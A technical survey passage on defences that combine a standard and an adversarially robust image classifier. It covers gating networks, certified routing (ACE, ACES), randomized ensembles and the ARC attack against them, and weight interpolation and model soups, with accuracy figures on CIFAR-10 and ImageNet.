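The gate gained much more clean accuracy than the plain average for a small additional loss of robustness. Its clean accuracy was 2.1 points higher than that of MixedNUTS, and its robust accuracy was 3.1 points lower. That difference may only reflect how each method was set to trade clean accuracy against robustness. The version of MixedNUTS tuned on 100 images scored 85.1% clean and 39.5% robust accuracy on a sample of 1,000 test images. At that level of clean accuracy, MixedNUTS, a formula with four fitted numbers, did about as well as the trained gate without needing an additional network.

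For these models, Bai and colleagues also limited the gate's choice of α to between 0.96 and 1 on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, where they built a second mixture from another robust model, the ranges were 0.84 to 0.99 and 0.815 to 0.915. These limits applied only at test time. In training, the gate could use any α from 0 to 1, so that attacks could fully exploit its mistakes and give it more varied training examples.

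Setting a minimum value for α reduces the damage an attacker can do by fooling the gate. By the margin lemma, if α cannot fall below 0.84, h's answer is safe whenever its margin stays above 0.19, even if the attacker controls the gate completely. If the minimum is 0.96, a margin of 0.042 is enough. However, the minimum also prevents g from correcting h's confident mistakes, even when the gate correctly treats the image as unaltered.

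### Why detecting attacks is hard

Past failures of attack detectors give reason to doubt that a gate can reliably recognize attacked images. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) reported ways to bypass ten detection methods. As Bai and colleagues recount, Carlini and Wagner brought the detection rate of Metzen's detector close to zero in that paper by treating the classifier and the detector as one larger network and searching for perturbations that fooled both. The detector worked against the kinds of attack in its training data, but not necessarily against others.

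Bai and colleagues argue that their gate resists such attacks better because it uses features from both networks and is trained on more varied attacks, including some aimed at the gate. Their results support this for AutoAttack. They acknowledge that training cannot cover every possible attack and that it is unclear how much variety is enough.

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) gave a more general reason for doubt. It defines a detector as a classifier that may reject an image instead of naming a class. A detector is robust on an image *x* at distance ε if it classifies *x* correctly and, for every perturbed version within ε, either names the correct class or rejects the image. Rejecting the unaltered image counts as an error, since a detector could otherwise succeed by rejecting everything.

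Tramèr proved that anyone with such a detector can build a classifier that is robust at distance ε/2 on at least as many images. Given a possibly perturbed image *x′*, the new classifier works as follows:

1. Run the detector on *x′*. If it names a class, return that class.
2. If it rejects *x′*, search all points within ε/2 of *x′* for one that the detector accepts, and return the class it gives there.

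Suppose the attacker has moved the original image *x* by at most ε/2, to *x′*. The search in step 2 must succeed, because *x* lies within ε/2 of *x′* and the detector accepts *x*. The search may find a different point first, but that point is also within ε/2 of *x′*, so it is within ε of *x*. The detector never accepts a wrong answer within that distance of *x*, so the class must be correct.

The argument resembles the standard result that an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many. Tramèr also proved the converse, that a classifier robust at ε/2 yields a detector robust at ε. The detector rejects an image if the classifier predicts a different class anywhere within ε/2 of it. But the detector's clean accuracy can be as low as the classifier's robust accuracy, because it also rejects unaltered images close to a decision boundary.

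The constructed classifier is far too slow to use, because searching every point within ε/2 is intractable for a neural network. The reduction therefore shows that a claim of robust detection at 8/255 implies the existence of a slow classifier that is equally robust at 4/255. It doesn't prove that robust detection is impossible or even difficult. Tramèr argues that such a classifier would still be surprising, because researchers know of no way to turn extra computation at test time into robustness. The evidence suggests that a lack of training data limits robust classifiers more than a lack of computing power does, and his construction uses no additional data.

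Tramèr used the result to check 14 published detectors, and the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any known. For example, the claimed robust accuracy of one CIFAR-10 detector was 75% against perturbations with a Euclidean length of up to 2.9. That implies a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at lengths up to 1.45, where the best known model reached 30%. Most of the 14 had been tested only against fixed attacks that did not try to evade detection, and later attacks broke many of them completely.

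More careful testing gives more modest results. Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Learning to Verify*, kept an ordinary classifier fixed and trained a second network, the verifier, on attacks designed to fool both. The system rejects an image if the verifier gives too low a probability to the classifier's chosen class. On CIFAR-10, it rejected about 5.5% of unaltered images. It accepted about 57% of the perturbed images that fooled the classifier at a limit of 8/255. This figure was almost the same for PGD, which was used to train the verifier, and for two attacks that were not.

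If attacks almost always fool the classifier, this system withstands them on about 43% of images. That figure is plausible by Tramèr's test, since the best classifiers had already reached about 79% at half that distance.

The verifier did much worse against perturbations limited by Euclidean length. About 96% of successful attacks on CIFAR-10 got past it, partly because the perturbations were so large. The limit was 3.0, while changing every value in a CIFAR-10 image by the full 8/255 produces a perturbation with a length of only about 1.7.

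### What this means for a gate

Tramèr's reduction implies that learning the perfect gate in Bai and colleagues' theorem without access to the correct labels would be a breakthrough in robust classification, even if h were a poor model. A system that returned g's answer when the gate selected g, and rejected the image when the gate selected h, would be a perfect detector of successful attacks on g. It would never return a wrong answer, and it would accept every unaltered image that g classifies correctly, which is 95.28% of them for the ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Tramèr's construction would turn this detector into a classifier with 95.28% robust accuracy at 4/255, compared with about 79% for the best model trained without external data when he wrote.

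But the mixture could match g's clean accuracy and h's robust accuracy with a much less capable gate. In the CIFAR-10 pair, h withstands AutoAttack on 53% of test images. h also classifies those images correctly without an attack, so the gate can choose h whether or not anyone has altered them. On the other 47%, h fails under attack anyway, so choosing g doesn't reduce robust accuracy, and the gate only has to make a good choice on the unaltered version.

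Such a gate would need to recognize the images on which h is reliable, both unaltered and after any permitted perturbation, but it would not need to detect attacks. Used as a detector, it would reject more than half of all unaltered images, so the reduction would not imply anything remarkable about it. Tramèr's result therefore does not rule out recovering all of g's clean accuracy without losing any of h's robustness.

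This easier task is still difficult because an attacker can try to make h look unreliable on an image where it is reliable. The gate trained on AutoAttack did not fully solve this problem, and its mixture lost about a fifth of h's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. MixedNUTS uses h's own confidence, instead of a gate, to indicate where h is reliable.

### Other gated mixtures of experts

Several recent defences also use a gate or router to combine experts, but the experts differ from one defence to another. Zhang and colleagues' dual-model system has a router inside both its standard and its robust model, but the weight α between the two models is fixed. *Divided We Fall* (Meymani and Razavi-Far, 2025) trains a gate together with nine ResNet-18 experts, of which one was first trained on ordinary images, four on single-step attacks and four on PGD. The output is an average of all nine experts' logits,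 weighted by the gate. *TaFD* (Xie, He and Fang, 2026) trains a router to identify the type of attack and select one of six experts. It is meant to withstand changes of colour as well as small perturbations of pixel values.

The table gives each system's accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the strongest pixel-value attack tried at a limit of 8/255:

| System | Clean accuracy | Strongest attack | Accuracy under attack |
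|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues, smaller models | 91.51% | Adaptive AutoAttack | 42.66% |
| Zhang and colleagues, α = 0.7, joint training | 92.29% | AutoAttack on the standard half | 45.55% |
| Meymani and Razavi-Far | 91.19% | 100-step PGD, three restarts | 64.2% |
| Xie and colleagues, ResNet-34 | 93.7% | 100-step Auto-PGD | 34.4% |

The attacks differ too much in strength for these figures to show which defence is best. Meymani and Razavi-Far's result is the highest, but they used only PGD and single-step attacks, and their PGD seems to have been unusually weak. An undefended ResNet-18 kept 37% accuracy under it, and other undefended networks kept up to 46%. In Bai and colleagues' experiments, 20-step PGD at the same perturbation limit left an undefended ResNet-18 with 0.10%. The 64.2% is therefore weak evidence of how the gate would perform under AutoAttack.

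AutoAttack also seems to work poorly on the dual-model system. After joint training, running AutoAttack on the whole system left 54.55% accuracy, but running it on the standard half alone left 45.55%. Without joint training, the gap was wider, at 33.64% against 14.34%. An attack with access to the whole system should do at least as much damage as an attack on one part, so AutoAttack must have missed perturbations that would have lowered accuracy further.

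The routers may be obstructing the attack. Each one sends the image to a single expert, and this choice changes abruptly, so the attack has no smooth gradient to follow. Against the standard model alone, targeting only the experts cut accuracy under AutoAttack from 14.25% to 2.95%. Routers can also weaken a defence. Zhang and colleagues found that perturbed images could make the router of an adversarially trained model switch to a less robust expert. They therefore also trained the expert with the second-highest weight to give stable answers under attack, which raised the robust model's accuracy under PGD from 53.74% to 69.09%.

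Xie and colleagues attacked their router on CIFAR-100 by adding a term to each attack's loss that rewarded making the router misidentify the attack type. Under Auto-PGD with a limit on the change to each pixel, the router's accuracy fell almost to zero, but the system's classification accuracy did not fall. They suggest that a perturbation must resemble another type of attack to fool the router, which makes it easier for the expert trained on that type to handle. Fooling the router also conflicts with causing a misclassification, so pursuing both goals can weaken the attack.

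The second explanation means the test may not have found the worst case. Even if it did, the result would not apply to a gate between g and h. Xie and colleagues trained all their experts adversarially, so an image sent to the wrong one still reaches a network with some robustness, whereas g has almost none.

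## What happens when only one of the two models answers?

A router sets the mixing weight α to either 0 or 1 for each image, so the standard classifier g or the robust classifier h classifies it alone. This can save computation, because one of the networks doesn't have to run on every image. But it also removes the protection of averaging, where a confident h can correct g's error on an attacked image. If the router sends that image to g, it will almost certainly be misclassified. The result therefore depends on how the router chooses, which can be by confidence, by certificate or at random.

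### The standard model's confidence

The rule that needs the least compute would run g first, accept its answer if it is confident, and otherwise run h. PGD attacks defeat this rule because they leave g more confident in its wrong answers than it normally is in its right ones. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) measured the effect on 14 networks. In a random pair of one unaltered and one attacked image, the unaltered image had the higher confidence 37% of the time at a perturbation limit of 2/255, 10.5% at 4/255 and 2.3% at 8/255, all below the 50% expected by chance.

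The router could instead distrust g when it is unusually confident, but these attacks didn't take any router into account. An attacker who knew the rule could stop raising the loss as soon as g's answer changed. The same study also tested another signal, a score for how stable a network's answer is under small changes to the image. At 4/255, the score ranked the pair correctly 80% of the time, but this fell to 9% when the attack also aimed for a stable wrong answer.

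### The robust model's confidence

The robust classifier's margin is a better signal, because adversarial training makes it hard for an attacker to lower. A router could use h's answer if h's margin is above a threshold *t*, and g's answer otherwise. If h is right and its margin stays above *t* for every permitted perturbation, the attacker can neither change h's answer nor divert the image to g. In Bai and colleagues' ResNet-18 pair, h's median margin is 0.933 on attacked images it gets right and 0.378 on clean images it gets wrong, so a threshold of 0.6 would send a typical image of the first kind to h and of the second kind to g.

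The margin rule resembles the one inside MixedNUTS, which compares the probability h gives to its own predicted class with the probability h gives to g's. The margin rule needs less computation, since g has to run only when h's margin is small, but it doesn't consider which class g predicts. It can therefore return a class to which h gives almost no probability, whereas MixedNUTS would usually keep h's answer in that case.

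*Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (2026) reports how well the confidence of robust networks separates their right answers from their wrong ones. For a network with ordinary adversarial training, a randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one 86.8% of the time on clean images and 97.5% under AutoAttack. For TRADES, the figures were 79.9% and 93.0%. The AutoAttack figures may be too favourable, because AutoAttack normally discards failed perturbations, so the right answers may come from unaltered images. A router also has to separate right answers under attack from wrong answers on clean images, which these figures don't measure.

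*Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* (Lei, Yang and Zhang, 2026) presents ZePAD, a system that protects classifiers built on public encoders, which are networks that turn images into features for many different tasks. The defender fine-tunes two public encoders on attacked images for one branch and trains another encoder on only unaltered images for the second. ZePAD decides between the branches by comparing their confidence, on the theory that a network is more confident about inputs that resemble its training data.

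ZePAD's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, averaged over eleven encoders pre-trained on the same dataset, was 93.57%, compared with 93.34% for the baseline. Lei and colleagues also report large gains in robustness, but they assume the attacker designs perturbations using the public encoder, so the ordinary branch is not the target and its confidence may well fall on attacked images. A white-box attacker could target that branch directly and raise its confidence in a wrong answer, as PGD does with g.

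### Disagreement between models

An attacker can hide an attack on g from a router that checks for disagreement only by making h choose the same wrong class, which is much harder than making g confident. But with only two models, the router can't tell from disagreement alone which one to use. If it returns g's answer when the two agree and h's answer when they differ, it always returns h's answer, so it also needs another signal, such as h's margin, or more networks.

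Jung and Lau (2026), in *Laws of Learning Dynamics and the Core of Learners*, route each input by how much 16 networks disagree on it. Eight are trained normally and eight are specialists trained on weakly attacked images. They measure disagreement with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. Entropy measures uncertainty and is zero when one class has all the probability. If two networks each give all the probability to a different class, the average prediction is uncertain although neither individual prediction is, so the divergence is high. If both give the same two classes 50% each, the divergence is zero because their predictions are uncertain but identical.

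When the divergence is below a threshold, the system returns the average of the 16 networks. Otherwise, it uses four more networks trained on images that the first group had passed on. Routing reached 86.83% accuracy on a mixture of unaltered, weakly attacked and strongly attacked images, compared with 78.44% for a plain average of all the networks. The attacks targeted the original eight networks.

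Jung and Lau then attacked the systems with Auto-PGD, limiting the perturbation's Euclidean length to 0.7. The routed system kept 63.02% accuracy and the plain average 23.95%. But the comparison favours the router, because the attack on each image used only the gradients of the group of networks that answered for the unaltered version. If the perturbation increased disagreement enough to change the route, the attack had targeted networks that no longer gave the answer. Jung and Lau acknowledge this and leave attacks that follow the changing route to future work. They also note that disagreement can't be used to detect errors when all the networks are confidently wrong in the same way.

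### Choosing by certificate

A certified router avoids relying on a particular attack, because it comes with a proof that covers every permitted perturbation. Müller, Balunovic and Vechev (2021), in *Certify or Predict*, combined an accurate network, which they call the core network, with a smaller network whose answers can be certified. A selector *s*(*x*), equal to 1 or 0, decides which one answers:

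$$F(x) = s(x)\,c(x) + (1 - s(x))\,g(x)$$

Here *c* is the certified network and *g* the core network. The architecture is called ACE.

The combination is certified only up to the smaller of two radii, one within which *c* keeps its answer and one within which the selector keeps choosing *c*. Suppose *c* is provably right about a picture for every perturbation up to 2/255, but a perturbation of 1/255 changes the selector's output from 1 to 0. An attacker can then send the picture to the core network and look for a perturbation that fools it. The certificate for *c* still holds, but it doesn't protect the combination because *c* no longer gives the answer.

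Images that the selector sends to the core network usually have no certificate. In the instructions for the published code, eth-sri's *ACE*, the developers recommend against trying to certify the core network because it is too large and was not trained for certification.

On CIFAR-10, Müller and colleagues reached 90.1% clean accuracy. Their certified accuracy, the share of images proven to be classified correctly under any perturbation up to 2/255, was 27.5%. Earlier certified defences lost much more clean accuracy for a similar guarantee. But the 2/255 limit is a quarter of the usual 8/255, and more than two-thirds of the images the system classifies correctly have no guarantee.

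The selector can be a separate network or an entropy rule, which chooses *c* when the entropy of *c*'s output is below a threshold. The entropy rule is a certified form of routing by the robust model's confidence. Either selector only has to recognize images that *c* can handle reliably, not detect attacks.

### Certified routing on ImageNet

The proofs in ACE track every output that a network could produce within the perturbation limit, which is too expensive for large networks. Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2022), in *Robust and Accurate*, therefore replaced them with randomized smoothing and called the new version ACES. ACES takes a majority vote over noisy copies of the image, once for the selector and once for the certified network. There are three possible outcomes:

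- If the selector reliably chooses the certified network, ACES returns that network's class and the smaller of the two radii.
- If the selector reliably chooses the core network, ACES returns the core network's class with no certificate.
- If the vote is too close, ACES returns a class only if both networks agree on it, and otherwise gives no answer.

Smoothing already requires many runs of the certified network, so one run of a much larger core network adds little to the cost. On ImageNet, Horváth and colleagues used an EfficientNet-B7 as the core network and a smoothed ResNet-50 as the certified one. Changing the entropy threshold moves the system from one to the other without any retraining. The certificates in this table cover perturbations with a Euclidean length of up to 1.0:

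| Entropy threshold | Sent to the certified network | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0.0% | 83.4% | 0.0% |
| 0.1 | 45.0% | 80.0% | 28.2% |
| 0.2 | 63.8% | 75.4% | 35.8% |
| 0.3 | 78.0% | 68.8% | 39.2% |
| 1.0 | 100.0% | 57.2% | 42.2% |

At a threshold of 0.1, ACES recovers 87% of the gap in clean accuracy between the two networks and keeps 67% of the certified accuracy. Raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.3 lowers clean accuracy by 11.2 points and raises certified accuracy by 11 points, so the best setting depends on how much a user values the guarantee.

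The selector's own certificate accounts for part of the loss. At a threshold of 0.1, the selector sends 45.0% of unaltered images to the certified network, but it provably keeps that choice for only 31.8% of images at a radius of 1.0. Almost nine-tenths of those images are also certified as correct, which suggests that entropy is good at identifying images the network can handle. A separate selection network worked much better than entropy in Müller and colleagues' earlier setting, but entropy did better with smoothing.

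Averaging shrinks every certified radius, whereas routing leaves the radius unchanged whenever the selector's radius is at least as large. But routing gives no protection to images that the selector sends to the core network, and an attacker with full access can see which images these are.

### Choosing by chance

If the network is chosen at random, the attacker cannot know which one will answer. *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues, 2020) analyses this as a game in which a defender chooses a classifier and an attacker chooses how to alter each image. It proves that the game has no pure Nash equilibrium, meaning a pair of fixed choices that neither player could improve alone, if the attacker is penalized even slightly for altering images. Any fixed classifier has a best attack, and some other classifier does better against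 that attack. Rock-paper-scissors is similar, because an opponent can beat any fixed move, so players do better to choose at random.

Randomizing helps if the perturbations that fool one network don't fool the other. The attacker has to choose a single perturbation before the draw, so the attack works only when the draw selects the network it was made for. In Pinot and colleagues' illustration, an attacker can fool the original classifier on eight points. Adversarial training moves the decision boundary, which protects five of those points but exposes four others, leaving seven vulnerable. With the random mixture, six of the original eight attacks succeed half the time, as do three new ones. The expected number of successful attacks is 8 − 3 + 1.5 = 6.5.

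They also proved that, in this game, for any deterministic classifier, some random mixture does better. To build a mixture, they adversarially trained one network, generated adversarial images by attacking it, and trained a second network on those images in the ordinary way. The mixture used the first network with probability 0.8 and the second with probability 0.2. Under a 100-step PGD attack on CIFAR-10, it reached 55% accuracy, compared with 42% for the adversarially trained network alone. Clean accuracy fell from 83% to 80% because the second network was trained on attacked images and so was not a standard classifier. A later paper, *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (2021), extended the analysis to attackers who can also randomize.

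### The attack that broke the random mixture

Pinot and colleagues adapted PGD to attack their own defence. The attack used both networks and their probabilities to follow the gradient of the expected loss, which is the average of the two networks' losses weighted by those probabilities. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022) showed in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* that this was the wrong gradient to follow. They proved that, for linear classifiers, every step of the attack is the same as a PGD step against a single averaged classifier, which may differ from both classifiers in the mixture.

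A two-pixel example shows the problem. Suppose each classifier answers half the time, and the attacker can fool one by lowering the left pixel by more than 0.8 and the other by lowering the right pixel by more than 0.8. The total perturbation can have a Euclidean length of at most 1. The gradient of the expected loss points diagonally, so the attack lowers both pixels by about 0.71 and fools neither classifier. Lowering only the left pixel by 1 would have fooled one classifier and cut expected accuracy from 100% to 50%, but the diagonal perturbation produces a higher average loss because it brings both classifiers close to an error. More random restarts don't solve this, because they only help the attack find a higher average loss. In one of Dbouk and Shanbhag's tests, ten restarts left the mixture's measured accuracy slightly higher than before.

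Their own attack, ARC, targets the networks individually:

1. Start with the network that the mixture is most likely to use.
2. Estimate the shortest path from the current image to that network's decision boundary.
3. Move far enough in that direction to cross the boundary, if the step size allows it.
4. Keep the change only if the mixture's expected accuracy doesn't rise.
5. Do the same for the next network, and repeat the whole cycle in small steps.

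They rebuilt Pinot and colleagues' mixture with several architectures and chose the probabilities that gave the best result under the old attack. The mixture consistently used the adversarially trained network about 90% of the time. The table gives accuracy under attack at the usual pixel limits:

| Dataset and architecture | Robust network alone, PGD | Mixture, adaptive PGD | Mixture, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
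| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | 45.66% | 61.10% | 40.71% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 51.73% | 61.61% | 47.43% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-4 | 51.88% | 63.86% | 48.65% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-20 | 22.29% | 33.37% | 17.45% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 24.33% | 35.92% | 19.54% |

In every case, an apparent gain of about ten points or more became a loss of three to five points. When Dbouk and Shanbhag varied the probabilities and attacked with ARC, the best mixture always put all its probability on the robust network.

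### When can a random choice help?

Suppose g has 0% robust accuracy and h has 50%. On half of the images, h withstands every permitted perturbation, so the attacker fools g, and the mixture is right only when it draws h. On the other half, the attacker can fool either network. If one perturbation fools both, the mixture is always wrong. If none does, the attacker fools the more likely network, and the mixture is right when it draws the other. Expected robust accuracy then depends on the probability of drawing h:

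| Probability of drawing h | If no perturbation fools both | If one perturbation fools both |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 50% | 45% |
| 0.75 | 50% | 37.5% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 25% |
| 0.25 | 25% | 12.5% |

The mixture never does better than h alone. Even in the ideal case, it loses one success on the robust half for every one it gains on the vulnerable half.

Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, derived the general rule. Let $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$ be the two networks' error rates under attack, and let *P* be the share of images on which the attacker can fool either network but not both with the same perturbation. A random mixture is more robust than the better network if and only if

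$$P > |\eta_1 - \eta_2|$$

When this condition holds, the best mixture draws each network half the time and has an error rate of $\frac{1}{2}(\eta_1 + \eta_2 - P)$. When it doesn't, the better network should always answer. In the example, the error rates differ by 0.5, and *P* cannot exceed 0.5 because h is vulnerable on only half the images.

The same reasoning shows that Pinot and colleagues' 55% cannot be correct. Dbouk and Shanbhag report that the second network in this kind of mixture has no robustness. If the first network withstands attack on 42% of images, the mixture is right on those at most 80% of the time. On the other 58%, the attacker can fool the first network, so the mixture is right at most 20% of the time. The mixture's accuracy under attack is therefore at most 33.6% + 11.6%, or about 45%, even if no perturbation fools both networks.

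Random choice is also a poor way to recover clean accuracy. Averaging recovered about 70% of the missing clean accuracy in the ResNet-18 pair while keeping about 35% accuracy under PGD. To match that clean accuracy, a random mixture would have to draw g 70% of the time. An attacker who always targeted g would then reduce the mixture's accuracy to at most about 30%, and to much less if the same perturbations often fooled h.

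Networks with similar robustness are better candidates for random mixing. Dbouk and Shanbhag developed BARRE, a method that trains each new network on attacks against the whole random mixture, including the new network. With four ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, the mixture had 83.54% clean accuracy and 52.13% accuracy under ARC, compared with 80.96% and 48.72% for a single adversarially trained network. A mixture of four networks adversarially trained independently, from different random starting points, reached 80.99% and 51.43%. Since only one network runs on each image, these gains require no extra computation at inference.

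## Can the two models' weights be averaged instead?

Averaging outputs requires running both networks on every image, and routing still requires storing both. Weight interpolation avoids this by averaging the networks' parameters and running only the resulting network. If $\theta_{\text{standard}}$ and $\theta_{\text{robust}}$ list all the parameters of the two networks, the new network has the parameters

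$$\theta = (1-w)\,\theta_{\text{standard}} + w\,\theta_{\text{robust}}$$

A connection whose weight is 0.2 in the standard network and 0.6 in the robust one has a weight of 0.5 in the averaged network when *w* = 0.75. Users can change *w* at any time, and attack programs work on the averaged network without adaptation because it is an ordinary network.

However, the margin lemma doesn't apply to averaged weights. It works for mixed probabilities because they contain h's probabilities in a known proportion. A network's output is not a linear function of its weights, so a large margin for h on some image doesn't guarantee anything about the interpolated network. Interpolating two separately trained networks usually produces a network that doesn't work at all.

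### Why independently trained networks don't mix

Rebuffi, Croce and Gowal (2022), in *Revisiting Adapters with Adversarial Training*, trained two copies of ViT-B16, a vision transformer with 86 million parameters, on ImageNet. One had ordinary training and the other adversarial training. They then interpolated the weights and tested the results with 40-step PGD at a limit of 4/255:

| Share of the robust network, *w* | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
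|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82.64% | 0.00% |
| 0.1 | 78.56% | 0.01% |
| 0.2 | 43.25% | 0.14% |
| 0.3 | 1.72% | 0.09% |
| 0.5 | 0.14% | 0.01% |
| 0.8 | 1.38% | 0.06% |
| 0.9 | 28.72% | 8.56% |
| 1 | 76.88% | 56.19% |

Random guessing among 1,000 classes would be right 0.1% of the time, so the networks in the middle are practically no better than chance. Even at *w* = 0.9, the network loses 63% of the robust model's clean accuracy and 85% of its robust accuracy.

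One reason averaging can fail is that a network's hidden units have no fixed order. Take a tiny network with two inputs and two hidden units, each of which outputs the value it receives if that is positive and zero otherwise. Unit A receives the first input and has an output weight of +1, while unit B receives the second input and has an output weight of −1. A second network has the same two units in the opposite order, so it computes the same function. If we average the two networks' weights, each unit receives half of each input and both output weights are zero, so the averaged network outputs zero for every input. Nothing ensures that two large networks that start from different random weights will have the same feature in the same unit.

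Normalization can cause another mismatch. Many image classifiers use batch normalization, which rescales each unit's values with a mean and a variance stored during training. Suppose a unit's values have a variance of 4 in both networks but are uncorrelated between them. After averaging at *w* = 0.5, the variance is 2, while the average of the stored variances is still 4. The layer's output is then about 0.71 times as strong as it should be, and such errors can accumulate from layer to layer. Recomputing the statistics on training images removes this mismatch, but not the one between hidden units. The normalization mismatch also can't explain the collapse of ViT-B16, whose normalization layers compute new statistics for every image.

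### Barriers between standard and robust networks

A region of high loss between two good networks is called a loss barrier. Earlier research had found that a curved path can often avoid the barrier on the straight line. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging Mode Connectivity in Loss Landscapes and Adversarial Robustness*, tested whether the networks along such a path are also robust. They used the curve

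$$\theta(t) = (1-t)^2\,\theta_{\text{standard}} + 2t(1-t)\,\theta_{\text{mid}} + t^2\,\theta_{\text{robust}}$$

where *t* runs from 0 to 1. The two ends stay fixed, and training adjusts only $\theta_{\text{mid}}$, a third set of weights that bends the curve, to lower the average clean loss along the path. Halfway along, the network consists of one quarter of each original and one half of $\theta_{\text{mid}}$.

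For VGG networks on CIFAR-10, the clean loss stayed low along the path from the standard network to the robust one. But when Zhao and colleagues attacked nine networks along the path with ten-step PGD at 8/255, the loss on attacked images peaked between the two ends. They found such a peak even between two adversarially trained networks, so the networks in between were less robust than either. *Bridging Models to Defend* (2023) similarly studied a path between one network trained against perturbations that limit the change to each pixel and another trained against perturbations of limited Euclidean length, and found low robustness to both kinds of attack along it.

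A robust path could still exist despite the hill, because the clean loss doesn't measure robustness at the points in between. Zhao and colleagues found robust paths between two standard networks and between two robust ones by using adversarial training for the path itself. But that amounts to adversarially training a new set of weights, which combining existing models is meant to avoid.

### Fine-tuning from one robust network

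Weight averaging works much better when the networks share a starting point. Wortsman and colleagues coined the term "model soup" for an average of several networks fine-tuned from the same pre-trained one. Because fine-tuning starts from weights that already work, each hidden unit tends to keep roughly the same role in every copy. The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) attributes the success of such methods to the absence of a loss barrier on the straight line between the copies' weights. The copies must also have identical architectures, so that each parameter has a counterpart.

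Croce, Rebuffi and colleagues (2023) applied this to robust classifiers in *Seasoning Model Soups for Robustness to Adversarial and Natural Distribution Shifts*. They started with a ViT-B16 adversarially trained on ImageNet and fine-tuned a copy of it on unaltered images for between a third of a pass and three full passes through the training data. Interpolating between the original and the copy gave a smooth trade-off between clean and robust accuracy, without the collapse that Rebuffi and colleagues saw between independent networks. Longer fine-tuning improved the copy and generally the soups too. They measured robustness on 5,000 images with 40 steps of Auto-PGD, a weaker attack than the full AutoAttack.

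A few epochs of fine-tuning are enough to turn a robust network into a fairly accurate standard one, but Croce and colleagues note that short fine-tuning does not work well in the other direction. Someone who has only a standard network therefore needs more than a short fine-tuning run to produce a robust one to average with it.

They also made soups of networks with different kinds of robustness. On CIFAR-10, they took a network trained against attacks that limit the change to each pixel, and fine-tuned copies of it against two other types of attack, which limit the perturbation's Euclidean length or the sum of its absolute changes. The best soup of the three networks correctly classified 42.0% of images under all three types of attack. A single network trained on the worst of the three attacks for each image reached 47.2%, but changing its balance of robustness between attack types would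 require retraining.

### Sharing almost every weight

Rebuffi and colleagues reduced the difference between the two networks much further by using adapters, which are small groups of parameters specific to one kind of data. All other parameters are the same for every image. Let ψ be the shared parameters, and let $\phi_{\text{clean}}$ and $\phi_{\text{adv}}$ be the adapters for unaltered and attacked images. Training minimizes

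$$k\,L(x;\,\psi,\phi_{\text{clean}}) \;+\; (1-k)\max_{\delta} L(x+\delta;\,\psi,\phi_{\text{adv}})$$

where *k* is the share of the loss that comes from unaltered images. After training, the network has a clean mode and a robust mode, depending on which adapter it uses, and interpolating between them changes only the adapter.

The smallest adapter they tried was the classification token. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers, called a token. It also processes one additional token that doesn't come from the image, and whose 768 starting values it learns in training. Storing two versions of this token adds 768 parameters to the network's 86 million. The table compares this network, trained with *k* = 0.5, with networks that have no adapters:

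| Training on ImageNet | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 40-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.64% | 0% |
| Adversarial | 76.88% | 56.19% |
| Both losses, no adapter | 82.37% | 0% |
| Both losses, two tokens: clean mode | 83.56% | 0.01% |
| Both losses, two tokens: robust mode | 77.69% | 49.87% |

Without the additional token, training on both losses left the network with no robustness. Rebuffi and colleagues say they have no theoretical explanation for why so few parameters make such a difference.

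Lowering *k* to 0.4 improved both modes. The clean mode classified 83.76% of unaltered images correctly, and the robust mode withstood PGD on 52.19%. Under a stronger test that combined AutoAttack with another attack, the robust mode was correct on 49.55%, compared with 54.15% for the purely adversarially trained network. Sharing weights therefore lowered robustness by between four and five points, even before any interpolation. But the clean mode was about a point more accurate than an ordinarily trained network, which is rare when a network also has to be robust.

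They then compared averaging the two tokens with averaging the output probabilities of the two modes. Both columns show clean accuracy on ImageNet for the network trained with *k* = 0.4:

| Share of the robust mode, *w* | Average of the tokens | Average of the probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 83.76% | 83.76% |
| 0.1 | 83.69% | 83.73% |
| 0.3 | 83.05% | 83.62% |
| 0.5 | 81.49% | 83.24% |
| 0.7 | 79.74% | 82.15% |
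| 0.9 | 78.63% | 79.97% |
| 1 | 78.25% | 78.25% |

The same *w* can give the two methods different amounts of robustness, so the higher figures on the right don't show which method is better. When Rebuffi and colleagues plotted clean accuracy against robust accuracy, averaging probabilities gave the better trade-off. Averaging tokens came close with half the computation, since it runs the network only once per image.

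On natural changes to the data, the soup's advantage comes almost entirely from the joint training. The best soup averaged 61.23% accuracy over ImageNet and seven variants of it, including sketches and corrupted photographs. An ensemble of two independently trained networks averaged 58.99%, but the jointly trained network's clean mode alone reached 61.18%. Averaging the two modes' probabilities instead of their weights gave 62.18%.

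### Going beyond the two networks

The formula also allows *w* to be below 0 or above 1. A value above 1 moves past the robust network, away from the standard one, and a negative value moves past the standard one. With the two tokens, *w* = 1.05 raised robust accuracy from 52.19% to 52.26%, and *w* = −0.05 raised clean accuracy from 83.76% to 83.81%. These gains are negligible, at about 35 and 25 of the 50,000 validation images.

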